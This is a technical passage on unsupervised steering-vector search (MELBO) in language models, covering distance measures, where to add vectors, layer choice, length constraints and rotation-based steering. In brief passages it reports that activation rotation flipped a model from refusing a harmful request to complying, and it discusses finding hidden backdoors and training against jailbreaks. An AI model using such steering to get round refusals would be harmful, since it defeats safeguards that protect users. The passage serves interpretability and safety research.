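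The average can also be unrepresentative. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches its main directions, differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians. A direction could therefore rank first after averaging without being the best one for any single prompt.

Mack expected separate measurement to find more diverse vectors and averaging to find vectors that generalise slightly better, but had not tested this systematically. The mathematics partly supports the second expectation, since averaging favours vectors that change the activations in the same way everywhere. However, averaging could miss a vector that makes a model write code in response to every prompt but changes the activations quite differently each time.

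### Has anyone compared the measures?

No published experiment appears to run the same label-free search with all three measures and compare the resulting behaviours. The closest test is in *FishBack*, where Wang and colleagues instead start from a chosen change, such as turning "run" into "runs", and look for the steering direction that achieves it with the least effect on other words. They compared a version that uses the KL matrix with one that uses the identity matrix, which treats all directions at the source layer as equally disruptive. In the median case, the identity version caused 1.30 times as much unwanted KL divergence on GPT-2 Small. The ratio was 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B, in the early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.

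These results show that the KL matrix contains useful information about side effects. They are much weaker evidence about which measure a label-free search should maximise. The comparison didn't include Euclidean distance at a target layer, and it scored both versions by KL divergence, which favours the version designed to keep it low.

Some evidence also suggests that a KL-based search can work without labels. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* used a modified KL loss to train 20 LoRAs (small add-ons to a model's weights) on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Five corresponded to steering vectors with an interpretable effect. This success rate isn't comparable with MELBO's, because a LoRA can change a model in more ways than a single vector can.

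Euclidean distance remains the usual choice mainly because Mack and Turner tried it first and it produced interesting vectors. A fair comparison would be relatively easy to run, since it could change only the measure and keep the model, prompts, radius and random starts fixed. Someone who doesn't know which measure produced each vector would then have to judge the steered text, because scoring the vectors by any of the three measures would favour the search that maximised it.

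## Where should the vector be added, and at which layer should its effect be measured?

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a steering vector both as something added to the residual stream at an early layer and as a bias on the output of that layer's MLP block. A bias is a constant added to a calculation's result regardless of the input. In most transformers, these are the same intervention. A bias of the same length elsewhere in the layer can have a quite different effect.

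### A bias on the MLP output

Let x be the residual stream at one token, just after the attention block of layer 8. The MLP block computes MLP(x) and adds it, so the stream leaves the layer as x + MLP(x). With a bias θ on the MLP's output, it leaves as

x + (MLP(x) + θ) = (x + MLP(x)) + θ.

The right-hand side is the stream after layer 8 with θ added. A bias applies at every token, so editing it this way adds θ to the stream at every token. Layer 9's attention block is the first to receive the changed stream.

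Adding the vector as a bias is convenient because it becomes part of the weights, so the steered model runs without extra code. According to *Implementing activation steering*, attention and MLP modules can have the structure this requires, but the residual stream usually doesn't. Some models, including Llama, have no MLP bias by default, so the researcher has to create one.

The equivalence fails in models that normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. If θ is added before that normalisation, the stream leaves the layer as x + norm(MLP(x) + θ). Leaving aside the learned constants, the normalised output always has the same length, so a longer θ doesn't increase the block's contribution and only shrinks the MLP's share of it. For example, if the MLP's output is (3, 4), the block normally adds about (0.85, 1.13). With θ = (30, 0), it adds about (1.40,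 0.17), which removes most of the second entry. In these models, the vector should be added after the normalisation step.

### A bias on the MLP input

The reader who suggested cosine distance and KL divergence to Mack also asked about putting the bias in the first half of the MLP. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of input weights, W, applies a nonlinear function to the results (the pre-activations), and multiplies that function's output by the output weights. Adding a vector β to the normalised input n changes the pre-activations from Wn to Wn + Wβ, so it has the same effect as adding a bias of Wβ to the pre-activations. But most biases on the pre-activations don't correspond to any β, because an MLP usually has several times as many hidden units as inputs.

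β is added only inside this MLP, so later blocks receive only the resulting change in its output. That change differs from token to token even though β is fixed. Suppose β raises the pre-activation of one hidden unit by 3, and the nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero. If the pre-activation was −5 at one token, it becomes −2 and the unit's output stays at zero, but if it was 2 at another token, the output rises from 2 to 5.

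Most recent models, including Llama and Qwen, use a gated MLP, which makes the effect of β grow much faster. Each hidden unit has two pre-activations, a gate and a value, and its output is

SiLU(gate) × value, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. The bias changes both pre-activations in proportion to its length. If it raises the gate, both factors grow, and their product eventually grows with the square of the length. If it lowers the gate, the unit's output approaches zero. Fast growth therefore occurs only in some directions, but a search for the largest downstream difference tends to find them.

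If β is instead added before the normalisation layer, the MLP's output levels off as β gets longer. This is because the MLP receives norm(x + β), which approaches norm(β), and norm(β) doesn't depend on β's length.

A toy layer shows how much the choice of site can matter. The residual stream is (3, 4), and the MLP has a single gated hidden unit whose gate and value both equal the first entry of the normalised input. The unit writes its output to the stream with weight 1. The added vector is nonzero only in its first entry.

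| Length of the added vector | Change written by a bias on the MLP output | Change written by a bias on the input, after normalisation | Change written by a bias on the input, before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 117 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,170 | 1.10 |

Comparing sites at equal input lengths would therefore mostly compare strong interventions with weak ones. It's fairer to compare sites at equal lengths of the change they produce in the residual stream. A researcher can run the model with and without the bias, subtract the two streams just after the layer, average the length of the difference over tokens, and adjust the bias until this average reaches a chosen value. In the toy layer, a bias of length 10 on the output matches one of about 2.5 on the normalised input. No bias placed before the normalisation layer can match it, because the resulting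 change never exceeds about 1.1.

The choice of site also affects how hard it is to find a good radius. On the normalised input of a gated MLP, doubling the vector's length can roughly quadruple its effect, so the range of lengths between no effect and gibberish is probably narrow. When the vector is added before normalisation, a search gains almost nothing by making it very long, but may never find one that is strong enough. These conclusions come only from algebra, so they don't show which site brings out more interesting behaviours.

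### Attention blocks

A bias on the output of an attention block enters the residual stream halfway through the layer, so that layer's MLP receives it but its attention block doesn't. A bias on the previous layer's MLP output would reach both blocks, and a bias on the same layer's MLP output would reach neither. In a model with dozens of layers, moving the vector by half a layer seems unlikely to matter much, though this is only a guess from the algebra.

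A researcher can also steer a single attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each attention block. In Llama-3-8B, each head produces 128 numbers, which a matrix converts into a vector in the 4,096-dimensional stream. Adding a fixed bias to one head's output therefore has the same effect as adding a steering vector from a particular 128-dimensional subspace of the stream. A vector added to the whole stream at the same point could do everything this bias can. Steering a head can still be useful because the search has far fewer directions to try, provided the subspace contains good ones.

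An attention head's output at a token is a weighted average of "value" vectors from that token and earlier ones, with weights that sum to 1. Adding the same bias to every value vector is therefore equivalent to adding it to the head's output. The head calculates the weights from scores, which it gets by comparing a "query" vector with a "key" vector for each token. Adding the same bias to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on the weights or the output, provided it is added after token positions are encoded into the keys.

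Mack and Turner left attention outputs to future work. They suggested letting the search act on several modules and layers at once, with a penalty that would limit it to a few of them.

Work with labelled examples suggests that the choice of attention heads matters. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of long responses that differ in some behaviour, such as writing in verse or in prose. They estimate how much each component of the model causes the difference, then steer the components with the largest effect. In tests of refusal, sycophancy and style across three language models, steering a small set of heads chosen this way worked better than steering heads chosen by how well a probe (a simple classifier) can read the behaviour from them. So a head that carries information about a behaviour isn't necessarily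 a good place to change it, which supports MELBO's general approach of selecting by effect. But this result compares ways of choosing heads, so it doesn't show whether a label-free search should use heads or MLP outputs.

### Letting the vector depend on the token

A single vector applied at every token may not be enough to bring out some behaviours. Mack and Turner therefore also tried what they call a steering adapter. It is a LoRA on the MLP's output weights, trained to maximise the same downstream difference as a steering vector. The adapter consists of pairs of vectors, and the number of pairs is its rank. At a token where the MLP's hidden units have activations h, it adds

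R × [ (a₁·h) b₁ + (a₂·h) b₂ + … ]

to the residual stream. Each dot product a·h is a number that depends on the token, and it determines how much of the corresponding b the adapter adds. With one pair and R = 2, a token where a·h = 3 receives 6b, a token where it is 0 receives nothing, and a token where it is −1 receives −2b. With more pairs, the direction of the added vector can change from token to token as well. Mack and Turner find it plausible that the hidden activations already contain the information needed to choose the right direction, which is why they make the vector depend on h.

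The search needs to limit the adapter's size for the same reason that it fixes the length of a steering vector. Mack and Turner fix the length of each column a and b of the adapter's two matrices and use R to set the overall scale. They also tried limiting the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) and the largest singular value. Their subjective impression was that fixing the column lengths gave the most interesting adapters, but they couldn't say which method was best.

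Column normalisation doesn't fix the length of the vector that the adapter adds, because this also depends on h. Even with normalised columns, the same R can also allow a stronger intervention at a higher rank, because two identical pairs of length-1 columns act like one pair of twice the strength. As with input biases, it is safest to compare adapters by the change they write to the stream.

Their main example is an adapter for Qwen-1.8B-Base, which they trained on a single arithmetic problem and called a "Portuguese math-reasoning" adapter. The problem gives a = 8 + 2 and b = 9 + 1 and asks for a × b. The steered model explained its solution in Portuguese but got 17 instead of 100. It also answered in Portuguese when the problem contained other numbers, but made different mistakes each time, giving −24, 12 and 10 for three versions whose correct answers are 24, 60 and 110. The switch to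 Portuguese therefore carried over to new problems, but the model showed no real reasoning on them.

Mack and Turner's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less coherently than steering vectors. They didn't find this surprising, since an adapter has more freedom to fit one prompt. Even a rank-one adapter has a parameter for every hidden unit of the MLP and one for every dimension of the residual stream. But the Portuguese example is weak evidence for this impression. Without steering, the model solved only 11% of similar problems, so the mistakes may come more from the model than from the adapter.

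The example doesn't show that adapters are needed either. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day project from an AI safety training programme, repeated the original search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in 2024 and found single fixed vectors that made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese. A convincing case for adapters would require a behaviour that no fixed vector can produce.

### Which tokens should the vector change?

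A search can add the vector at one set of tokens and measure its effect at another. For example, it can add the vector at every token but measure the change at only the last few. In all their examples, Mack and Turner added the vector at every token, including those the model generated after the search had ended.

Adding the vector θ at every token doesn't make its effect on an attention head grow with the length of the prompt. If θ shifts every value vector by the same amount, their weighted average shifts by that amount, whether there are 10 tokens or 1,000. If θ is added at only one token, and a head gives that token 5% of its attention, the average shifts by only 5% as much. These figures are approximate because the normalisation layer makes the shift larger at some tokens than at others.

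Adding the vector at the first token may have little effect. Suppose the residual stream there has a length of 8,000, about the size of the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while at other tokens it has a length of 50. A vector of length 7 at right angles to the stream turns it by about 8 degrees at the other tokens, but by only about 0.05 degrees at the first. The next block's input at the first token is therefore almost unchanged, so leaving that token unsteered would probably make little difference in such a model.

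Adding a vector doesn't change activations at earlier tokens, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A vector added only at the end of a prompt therefore can't change how the model has processed the question, though it can change how the model uses that information at later tokens. This could matter for vectors that change how the model interprets an ambiguous question. Mack and Turner suggested a penalty that would make an adapter act at only a few informative tokens, but left it for later work.

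### Choosing the source and target layers

Mack and Turner based their choice of layers on the common hypothesis that a transformer's early layers extract the text's meaning, its middle layers turn this into a high-level plan, and its last layers turn the plan into particular words. If so, a vector added fairly early can affect the plan, and a measurement taken before the last layers can detect a change in the plan rather than in the wording.

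Both ends of the network have drawbacks. A vector added at the very start acts on word embeddings, before the model has combined them into anything like a request or a topic. A vector added near the end has few blocks left to process it, so it works mainly by directly raising the scores of particular tokens. The residual stream also usually has a larger norm by then, so a vector of the same length changes it proportionally less. Measuring the effect in the last few layers has a similar drawback, because the search may favour vectors that change the wording but not the behaviour.

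In his later work on deep causal transcoders, Mack also argues for a fairly large gap between the two layers. Each layer may compute many features that later layers hardly use, and the effects of these features should fade over several layers. Suppose two directions start with equal effects, but the effect of the unimportant one shrinks by 20% at every layer while that of the important one stays the same. The important direction then has 1.25 times the effect of the other after one layer, and about 9 times after ten. A wide gap also covers more circuits (groups of components that together carry out some function). If a model detects a harmful request at layer 12 and triggers a refusal at layer 18, a search from layer 10 to layer 20 can act on the whole process, while a search starting at layer 14 can act only on the later part.

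Mack also gives reasons not to make the gap too wide. With a wider gap, each step of the search runs through more layers and takes more compute. A deep network may erase some directions in the stream and reuse them for something else, so an early effect could disappear before the target layer. A transcoder may approximate many layers of computation poorly, though this concern doesn't apply to the original search.

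Researchers have used three rules for choosing the layers, which give quite different answers in models of different depths:

| Rule | 16 layers | 24 layers | 32 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 to eight layers before the end | 8 → 8 | 8 → 16 | 8 → 24 | 8 → 56 |
| A quarter to three-quarters of the depth | 4 → 12 | 6 → 18 | 8 → 24 | 16 → 48 |
| Layer 10 to layer 20 | Not possible | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 |

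Mack and Turner's default, in the first row, doesn't work on Llama-3.2-1B. That model has 16 layers, so the source and target would be the same layer, and every vector of length R would produce a change of exactly R. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* used the proportional rule instead, which seemed to work pretty well. But the project didn't report a comparison with other pairs of layers, and it tuned the radius only for this pair.

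Mack tried the fixed gap, from layer 10 to layer 20, on two Qwen models, one with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters and the other with 64 layers and 32 billion parameters. The gap covers about a third of the smaller model but only a sixth of the larger one. He found qualitatively similar vectors in both, and the larger model's seemed to him more diverse and coherent. If this holds in general, the search could span the same number of layers in deeper models, which would save a lot of computation. The evidence is thin, because the test on the larger model used one prompt and took a couple of hours.

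The best source layer also seems to vary between models. On a modified version of Mistral-7B, Mack kept the gap at ten layers, tried several source layers, and found layer 5 particularly promising. Layer 10 had worked well on the Qwen model of about the same size. He chose the layer by looking at the steered text, so this shows that trying several layers can help but doesn't give others a rule for choosing one.

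A source layer that works isn't necessarily where the model normally starts the behaviour. Mack and Turner suggest using the search to check other interpretability methods. If researchers believe that the circuit for a behaviour starts at layer 15, but a vector added only at layer 10 can bring out the behaviour, Mack and Turner think the original analysis must be incomplete. This doesn't follow, because a vector added at layer 10 is usually still in the residual stream at layer 15 and may simply activate the circuit there. To test the claim, a researcher would also have to disable the circuit and see whether the vector still works.

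Ayyub and Strand's Jacobian method makes it possible to sweep systematically over pairs of layers with fairly little compute. A researcher would do better to compare the pairs by the text the model writes under each vector, with the radius tuned separately for each pair, than by the size of the downstream difference. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so picking the largest difference would tend to favor late target layers even if their vectors did nothing interesting.

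## Why does the vector grow without limit, and how is its length held fixed?

A search that maximizes Euclidean distance can always increase it by lengthening the steering vector, because the residual stream carries the vector to the target layer whatever the blocks in between do. The outputs of those blocks can change only by a limited amount in response.

### Why a longer vector scores higher

At one token, the change at the target layer is θ + c(θ), where c(θ) is the sum of the changes in the outputs of the blocks between source and target. Each block normalises the stream before processing it. After RMSNorm, the input's length is at most √d times the largest learned constant, where d is the number of dimensions, however large θ is. The block's output therefore has some maximum length B. This holds for attention too, because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which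 are computed from normalised inputs.

At most, steering can flip a block's output from length B in one direction to length B in the opposite one, which is a change of 2B. With K blocks in between, c(θ) is never longer than C = 2KB, and so

‖θ‖ − C ≤ ‖θ + c(θ)‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ + C.

For example, a search from layer 8 to layer 16 crosses 16 blocks. If no block's output is longer than 5, C is 160. A vector of length 10,000 then causes a change of 9,840 to 10,160, whichever way it points. At length 7, the formula allows anything from 0 to 167, so the direction can matter a lot. A search with no limit on length would soon get nearly all of its improvement from lengthening the vector rather than turning it.

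The reader who proposed cosine distance to Mack hoped that it would reduce this incentive. Cosine distance does limit the score, but the best score may still lie at infinite length. If we add a vector at right angles to an activation of length 10, and ignore how the blocks respond, the cosine distance is 0.11 when the vector has length 5, 0.29 at length 10, 0.90 at length 100 and 0.99 at length 1,000. The distance approaches 1 but never reaches it, so lengthening the vector always raises the score slightly.

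KL divergence levels off as well, because the model computes its output scores from a normalised stream. If the least likely token has a probability of 10⁻⁸ without steering, the divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one can't exceed −ln(10⁻⁸), or about 18.4. A vector can get close to this limit only by making the model nearly certain of a token that it would otherwise almost never choose.

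In both cases, an extremely long vector makes the stream at every token point along θ, so later blocks receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt. The blocks' responses may create a higher peak at a moderate length, but the search is not guaranteed to stop there. All three measures therefore need a control on length.

### Rescaling after every step

The simplest rule is the one in the training run described earlier. If g is the gradient of the objective and η is the step size, the update is

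θ ← R (θ + ηg) / ‖θ + ηg‖.

This holds the length at exactly R, but most of each step can go into lengthening the vector, which rescaling then undoes. Suppose θ is (10, 0), the gradient is (20, 1) and η = 1. The step leads to (30, 1), which is a turn of only 1.9 degrees after rescaling. Without the radial part of the gradient, the 20, the step would have led to (10, 1), a turn of 5.7 degrees. A bigger step doesn't solve this, since even an infinitely large one would turn θ by only 2.9 degrees. The example is realistic for long vectors. With p = 2, q = 1 and a single token, the squared distance is roughly R², and its radial slope is roughly 2R.

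Adam and AMSGrad have a worse problem, because they divide each entry of the gradient separately and so change its direction. Suppose the objective is 3x + 4y on the circle of radius 1. The peak is at (0.6, 0.8), where the gradient (3, 4) points straight outwards, so a plain step followed by rescaling changes nothing. But Adam divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, so it moves both entries by the same amount. A step of 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.9), which is a degree away from the peak after rescaling. Further steps move the vector the same way until it settles at about (0.71, 0.71). This only lowers the objective from 5 to 4.95 here, but it shows that the optimiser favours vectors whose entries are all the same size, for reasons unrelated to the model.

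### Removing the radial part of the gradient

This bias disappears if the algorithm removes the radial part before the optimiser receives the gradient:

g⊥ = g − (g·θ) θ / ‖θ‖².

At the peak, (0.6, 0.8), g⊥ is zero, so the vector stops moving once any momentum has decayed. At (0.71, 0.71), g⊥ is (−0.5, 0.5), which points back towards the peak.

Removing the radial part doesn't hold the length fixed by itself. A step at right angles to θ still lengthens the vector, because the new squared length is the old one plus the square of the step's length. A vector of length 1 that takes 100 such steps of length 0.1 ends up with length 1.41. Adam also tilts the step by dividing its entries by different amounts, and momentum retains directions that were tangent to the sphere at earlier positions but no longer are. The algorithm therefore still has to rescale the vector. Mack and Turner's search both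 removes the radial part and rescales, as the same reader noted approvingly.

A search can also move along the sphere itself. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which steers from labelled examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, uses the same projection together with the exponential map, a rule for following the sphere's surface. From a unit vector x, a tangent step of length a in the unit direction u leads to

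cos(a) x + sin(a) u.

With a step of 0.5, moving along the sphere turns the vector by 28.6 degrees, while stepping off the sphere and rescaling turns it by 26.6 degrees. The difference is negligible at the small steps of an ordinary search.

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) applies the idea to several vectors at once, adding a different one to each parallel generation to spread the activations over as large a volume as possible. Longer vectors would increase this volume indefinitely, so the method fixes their length and keeps them at right angles to each other. It takes one step along the tangent and then uses a polar retraction, which finds the nearest set of vectors that satisfies both conditions. For a single vector, the retraction is the same as rescaling it to the fixed length.

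### Writing the vector as R times a direction

The constraint can also go into the definition of the vector. The search adjusts an unconstrained vector v, and the model receives

θ = R v / ‖v‖.

The length of θ is then R whatever happens to v. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to v is

gᵥ = (R / ‖v‖) (I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²) g,

where I is the identity matrix. The middle factor removes the part of g that lies along v, so gᵥ is at right angles to v. This also follows without algebra, since doubling v doesn't change θ and the objective must therefore have zero slope in that direction.

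A step at right angles to v always lengthens v. If v has length 1 and the step has length 0.5, the new length is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, and v has turned by 26.6 degrees. At the next step, the factor 1/‖v‖ shortens the gradient. If the objective is just as steep, the step has length 0.45 and turns v, which now has length 1.12, by 21.8 degrees. The third step turns v by 19.0 degrees, the tenth by 11.8, and the hundredth by about 4, when v has length 2.7.

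This slowdown can be useful, because searches often need smaller steps near a peak. But it happens whether or not v is near one, and a single large step can make it severe. If the first step has length 10, v turns by 84 degrees, probably overshooting, and its length becomes about 10. On an equally steep slope, the next step turns v by less than 6 degrees, so the search may take a long time to recover. Adam doesn't prevent this, because it cancels the shrinking of the gradient but a step of a given length still turns a long v less than a short one. Resetting v to length 1 after each step fixes the problem, and makes the method almost the same as removing the radial part and rescaling.

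*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) follows up on MELBO and uses the discovered directions to train models against jailbreaks. It similarly separates direction from length, learning several unit vectors and adding each at a preset magnitude R.

### A penalty on length

Instead of fixing the length, a search can subtract a cost for it, and maximise f(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², where f is the original objective. The update becomes

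θ ← θ + η (g − λθ),

so each step pulls θ slightly back towards zero. The weight λ now controls the length indirectly, and how well this works depends on the objective.

Suppose that, for one token, a vector of length r causes a downstream difference of r + 5 once it is fairly long. With p = 2 and q = 1, the penalised score is (r + 5)² − (λ/2)r², which is highest at r = 10/(λ − 2). The best length is therefore 1 for λ = 12, 10 for λ = 3, and 100 for λ = 2.1. For λ = 2 or less, the vector grows without limit. For a direction with a stronger response, r + 10 instead of r + 5, the best length is twice as long at the same λ. This makes it hard to tell whether a vector has a large effect because of its direction or because it grew longer under the penalty.

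With q = 2, the objective is the distance itself, and the best length is 1/λ for both directions. This makes the penalty much easier to use, but a researcher might as well set the length directly.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) includes such a penalty in its objective, which pushes each activation towards examples of a target behaviour and away from examples of its opposite. In most of the experiments λ is zero, because the method usually takes only one gradient step to save computation. The step size alone sets the length of that change. λ couldn't have affected it, because the penalty is on the squared distance from the original activation, which has zero slope at that point.

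### A cap instead of a fixed length

A cap lets the vector be shorter than R. The simplest version takes an ordinary step and rescales the result only if it is too long:

θ ← θ × min(1, R / ‖θ‖).

With Euclidean distance, a cap on the vector's length usually gives the same result as a fixed length, because the vector grows until it reaches the cap. With cosine distance or KL divergence, the vector may stop growing before it reaches the cap. A cap also allows a search to start with no steering, although a MELBO search still has to start with at least a small random vector.

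*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) caps a vector's length while fitting it to 50 question-and-answer pairs that express a trait, such as a liking for cats. Training starts from the zero vector and applies a smooth bound in every forward pass to keep the vector short enough for the model to respond almost linearly. The paper then tries to recover this vector from text that the steered model produced. It rescales the recovered vector to the original's length before comparing how strongly the two express the trait. Any search with a cap needs a similar correction if its vectors come out at different lengths.

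A smooth cap on length, such as θ = R v / √(R² + ‖v‖²), can slow the search down. This formula keeps θ shorter than R. When v is as long as R, θ has 71% of the maximum length, and when v is ten times as long, it has 99.5%. By then, moving v sideways moves θ only a tenth as far. The Euclidean objective still increases slightly as v gets longer, so v keeps growing and the search changes the direction of θ more and more slowly.

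Limiting the vector's length doesn't necessarily limit the total intervention. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* adds the same vector at almost every layer. In a 32-layer model, this would mean 28 additions, all of which remain in the residual stream.

### Dividing the effect by the length

Another option is to maximise the downstream difference per unit of length, D(θ)/‖θ‖, where D is the distance at the target layer. The gradient of this ratio is

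(1 / ‖θ‖) ( ∇D − D θ / ‖θ‖² ),

and its second term pulls the vector inwards. By the growth argument, the ratio approaches 1 for very long vectors, so extreme length no longer pays. For very short vectors, it approaches the amount by which the Jacobian stretches the direction.

Maximizing this ratio can identify a useful length, but not always. Suppose the later layers barely respond to a direction until the vector reaches length 5, where their response suddenly adds 20 in the same direction. The ratio there is (5 + 20)/5 = 5, compared with 1 for a very short or very long vector, so the search would find the threshold. But suppose the response adds only 8, which gives a ratio of 2.6, and another direction has a Jacobian stretch of 3. The search then selects the other direction at a length close to zero, where it won't change a single word of the output. This is in effect the method of *Power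 Steering*, and the researcher still has to choose a length afterwards.

### A budget on the change in output

A researcher may care less about the vector's length than about how far it disturbs the model's predictions. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), which uses steering to shorten a model's written reasoning, analyses how large the output KL divergence can become when a unit vector v is added with strength γ. The small-step formula given earlier shows how a budget sets the strength. Writing κ for vᵀJᵀFJv, the divergence is about ½γ²κ, so a budget of ε allows

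γ = √(2ε / κ).

With ε = 0.1, a direction with κ = 0.05 gets a strength of 2, one with κ = 0.002 gets 10, and one with κ = 0.00002 gets 100. Directions that barely affect the output at small lengths therefore get very long vectors, and the small-step formula may be badly wrong at those lengths. Measuring the true divergence at each length would avoid this error but would require more forward passes.

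The KL budget suits a mild intervention better than a search for hidden behaviour. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.75 produces a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats at that position, and MELBO is meant to find changes of this kind. A KL budget also can't be combined with KL as the objective, because every direction that reaches the limit gets the same score.

### Measuring length relative to ordinary activations

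Another reader of Mack and Turner's post suggested measuring the vector's length relative to how much the model's ordinary activations vary in each direction. The search would fit a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ to those activations and limit θᵀΣ⁻¹θ instead of θᵀθ. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a limit of one standard deviation allows a vector of length 10 in the first direction but only 0.1 in the second.

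This limit would keep steered activations closer to ones the model normally produces, and might reduce gibberish. But the search would then rarely find directions that don't occur in activations on ordinary text. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the data could lie in one of those directions, so an auditor who used this limit would lose one of MELBO's main advantages over sparse autoencoders.

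### Addition, rescaling and rotation

Adding a steering vector can also change the activation's length, and researchers disagree about whether to preserve the original length. For example, if an activation has length 10 and a steering vector at right angles to it has length 5, their sum has length about 11.2.

- Plain addition gives an activation of length √(100 + 25), or 11.2, which has turned by 26.6 degrees.
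- Addition followed by rescaling gives the same turn but restores the length to 10. It does this by multiplying everything by 0.89, so the original content shrinks from 10 to 8.9 and the added vector from 5 to 4.5.
- Rotation by a set angle of 26.6 degrees gives the same result as addition followed by rescaling.

The next block produces the same output for activations that differ only in length, because its normalisation layer removes that difference. The extra length matters only once later blocks add their outputs to the stream.

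Addition and rotation differ more when the activation starts at another angle or has another length:

| Activation | Length after adding a vector of length 5 | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Length 10, at right angles to the vector | 11.2 | 26.6° |
| Length 10, cosine similarity 0.6 | 13.6 | 17.1° |
| Length 10, cosine similarity −0.6 | 8.1 | 29.7° |
| Length 50, at right angles to the vector | 50.2 | 5.7° |

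Rescaling afterwards changes the lengths in the table but not the turns. Rotation by a set angle would turn all four activations equally.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue for rotating activations partly because of this uneven effect. Activations grow from layer to layer, so a strength that works at one layer can be far too weak or too strong at another, whereas a given angle is the same change in direction at every layer. They also point out that adding a vector, however long, can never turn an activation by 180 degrees or more, while rotation can turn it by any angle. In an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the angle changed, the model went from refusing a harmful request to complying with it, and then to redirecting the user.

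Their method defines a fixed plane using a direction for the behaviour and a second direction, and rotates only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. *Selective Steering* (2026), which builds on the method, writes this as a projection onto the plane combined with a two-dimensional rotation matrix. The whole activation can turn by a much smaller angle than the part in the plane. For example, if an activation has length 10 and its part in the plane has length 2, rotating that part by 90 degrees turns the whole activation by only 16 degrees.

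Vu and Nguyen also apply the rotation after each normalisation layer, so it changes the blocks' inputs without being added to the stream. The growth argument doesn't apply here, because the change at the target layer consists only of the blocks' responses, which are bounded.

*Spherical Steering* (2026) instead rotates activations along the shortest path towards a target direction, which comes from positive and negative examples. It avoids addition because adding a vector changes the length of activations and may degrade free-form text. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which tests several steering methods on human values, explains that this method rotates an activation only if the activation points far enough towards the opposite of the target.

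### Does preserving the length help?

One argument for preserving the length is that activations at a given layer have similar lengths anyway, so a steered activation of a different length would be unusual. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports this for the last token in four models. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that it depends on the model and on which tokens one includes. They measured the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of the mean, three-quarters of the way through seven models. Four of them show the range:

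| Model | Generated tokens | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 7.2% | 478.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.6% | 8.8% | 126.1% |

Activation lengths vary so much across a prompt in Llama and Qwen partly because the first token's activation can be far longer than the rest. Rescaling each activation to its own original length avoids this problem, but rescaling them all to a shared length would not.

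A stronger argument is that the length seems to carry little information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes to read truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. On one sentiment dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with the full activation, 92.4% with its direction alone and 53.4% with its length alone. Results were similar for the other models and datasets, with accuracy near chance when the probes used length alone.

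They then tested whether length affects steering. They turned each activation to a chosen cosine similarity with the concept direction and set its length to between 0.9 and 1.2 times the original. They measured damage by dividing the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text by the unsteered model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a ratio of 1 means no damage. The table compares the original length with one 20% longer. The turns are for an activation that starts at right angles to the concept direction, and the task gains are in percentage points.

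| Cosine similarity | Turn | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a similarity of 0.7, the longer activations gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that strictly preserving the length is not always best. The results support this, but the benefit is largest where steering has already ruined the model. A model with 84 times its normal perplexity is hardly usable, and the task gain is also lower there than at 0.5. At 0.3, which achieves most of the task gain with a much smaller increase in perplexity, the length makes almost no difference. The results also vary widely between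 models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a perplexity ratio of 453 at a similarity of 0.7 and the original length, so if all seven models count equally, it alone contributes about 65 of the average of 151.8.

The results also help explain how plain addition compares with rotation. If an activation starts at right angles to the steering vector, using addition to reach a cosine similarity of γ multiplies the activation's length by 1/√(1 − γ²), so addition supplies the extra length automatically. The factor is 1.05 for a similarity of 0.3, 1.15 for 0.5 and 1.40 for 0.7. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose the strength of addition separately for each token, to turn the activation by the same angle as rotation, addition damaged the models much less than rotation did at high similarities.

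They suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information besides the concept. This explanation seems incomplete, because the next normalisation layer removes the extra length and leaves the concept with the same share of the block's input. The later blocks, which are responding to a strange input, also have less influence on a longer stream, and this may matter more. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

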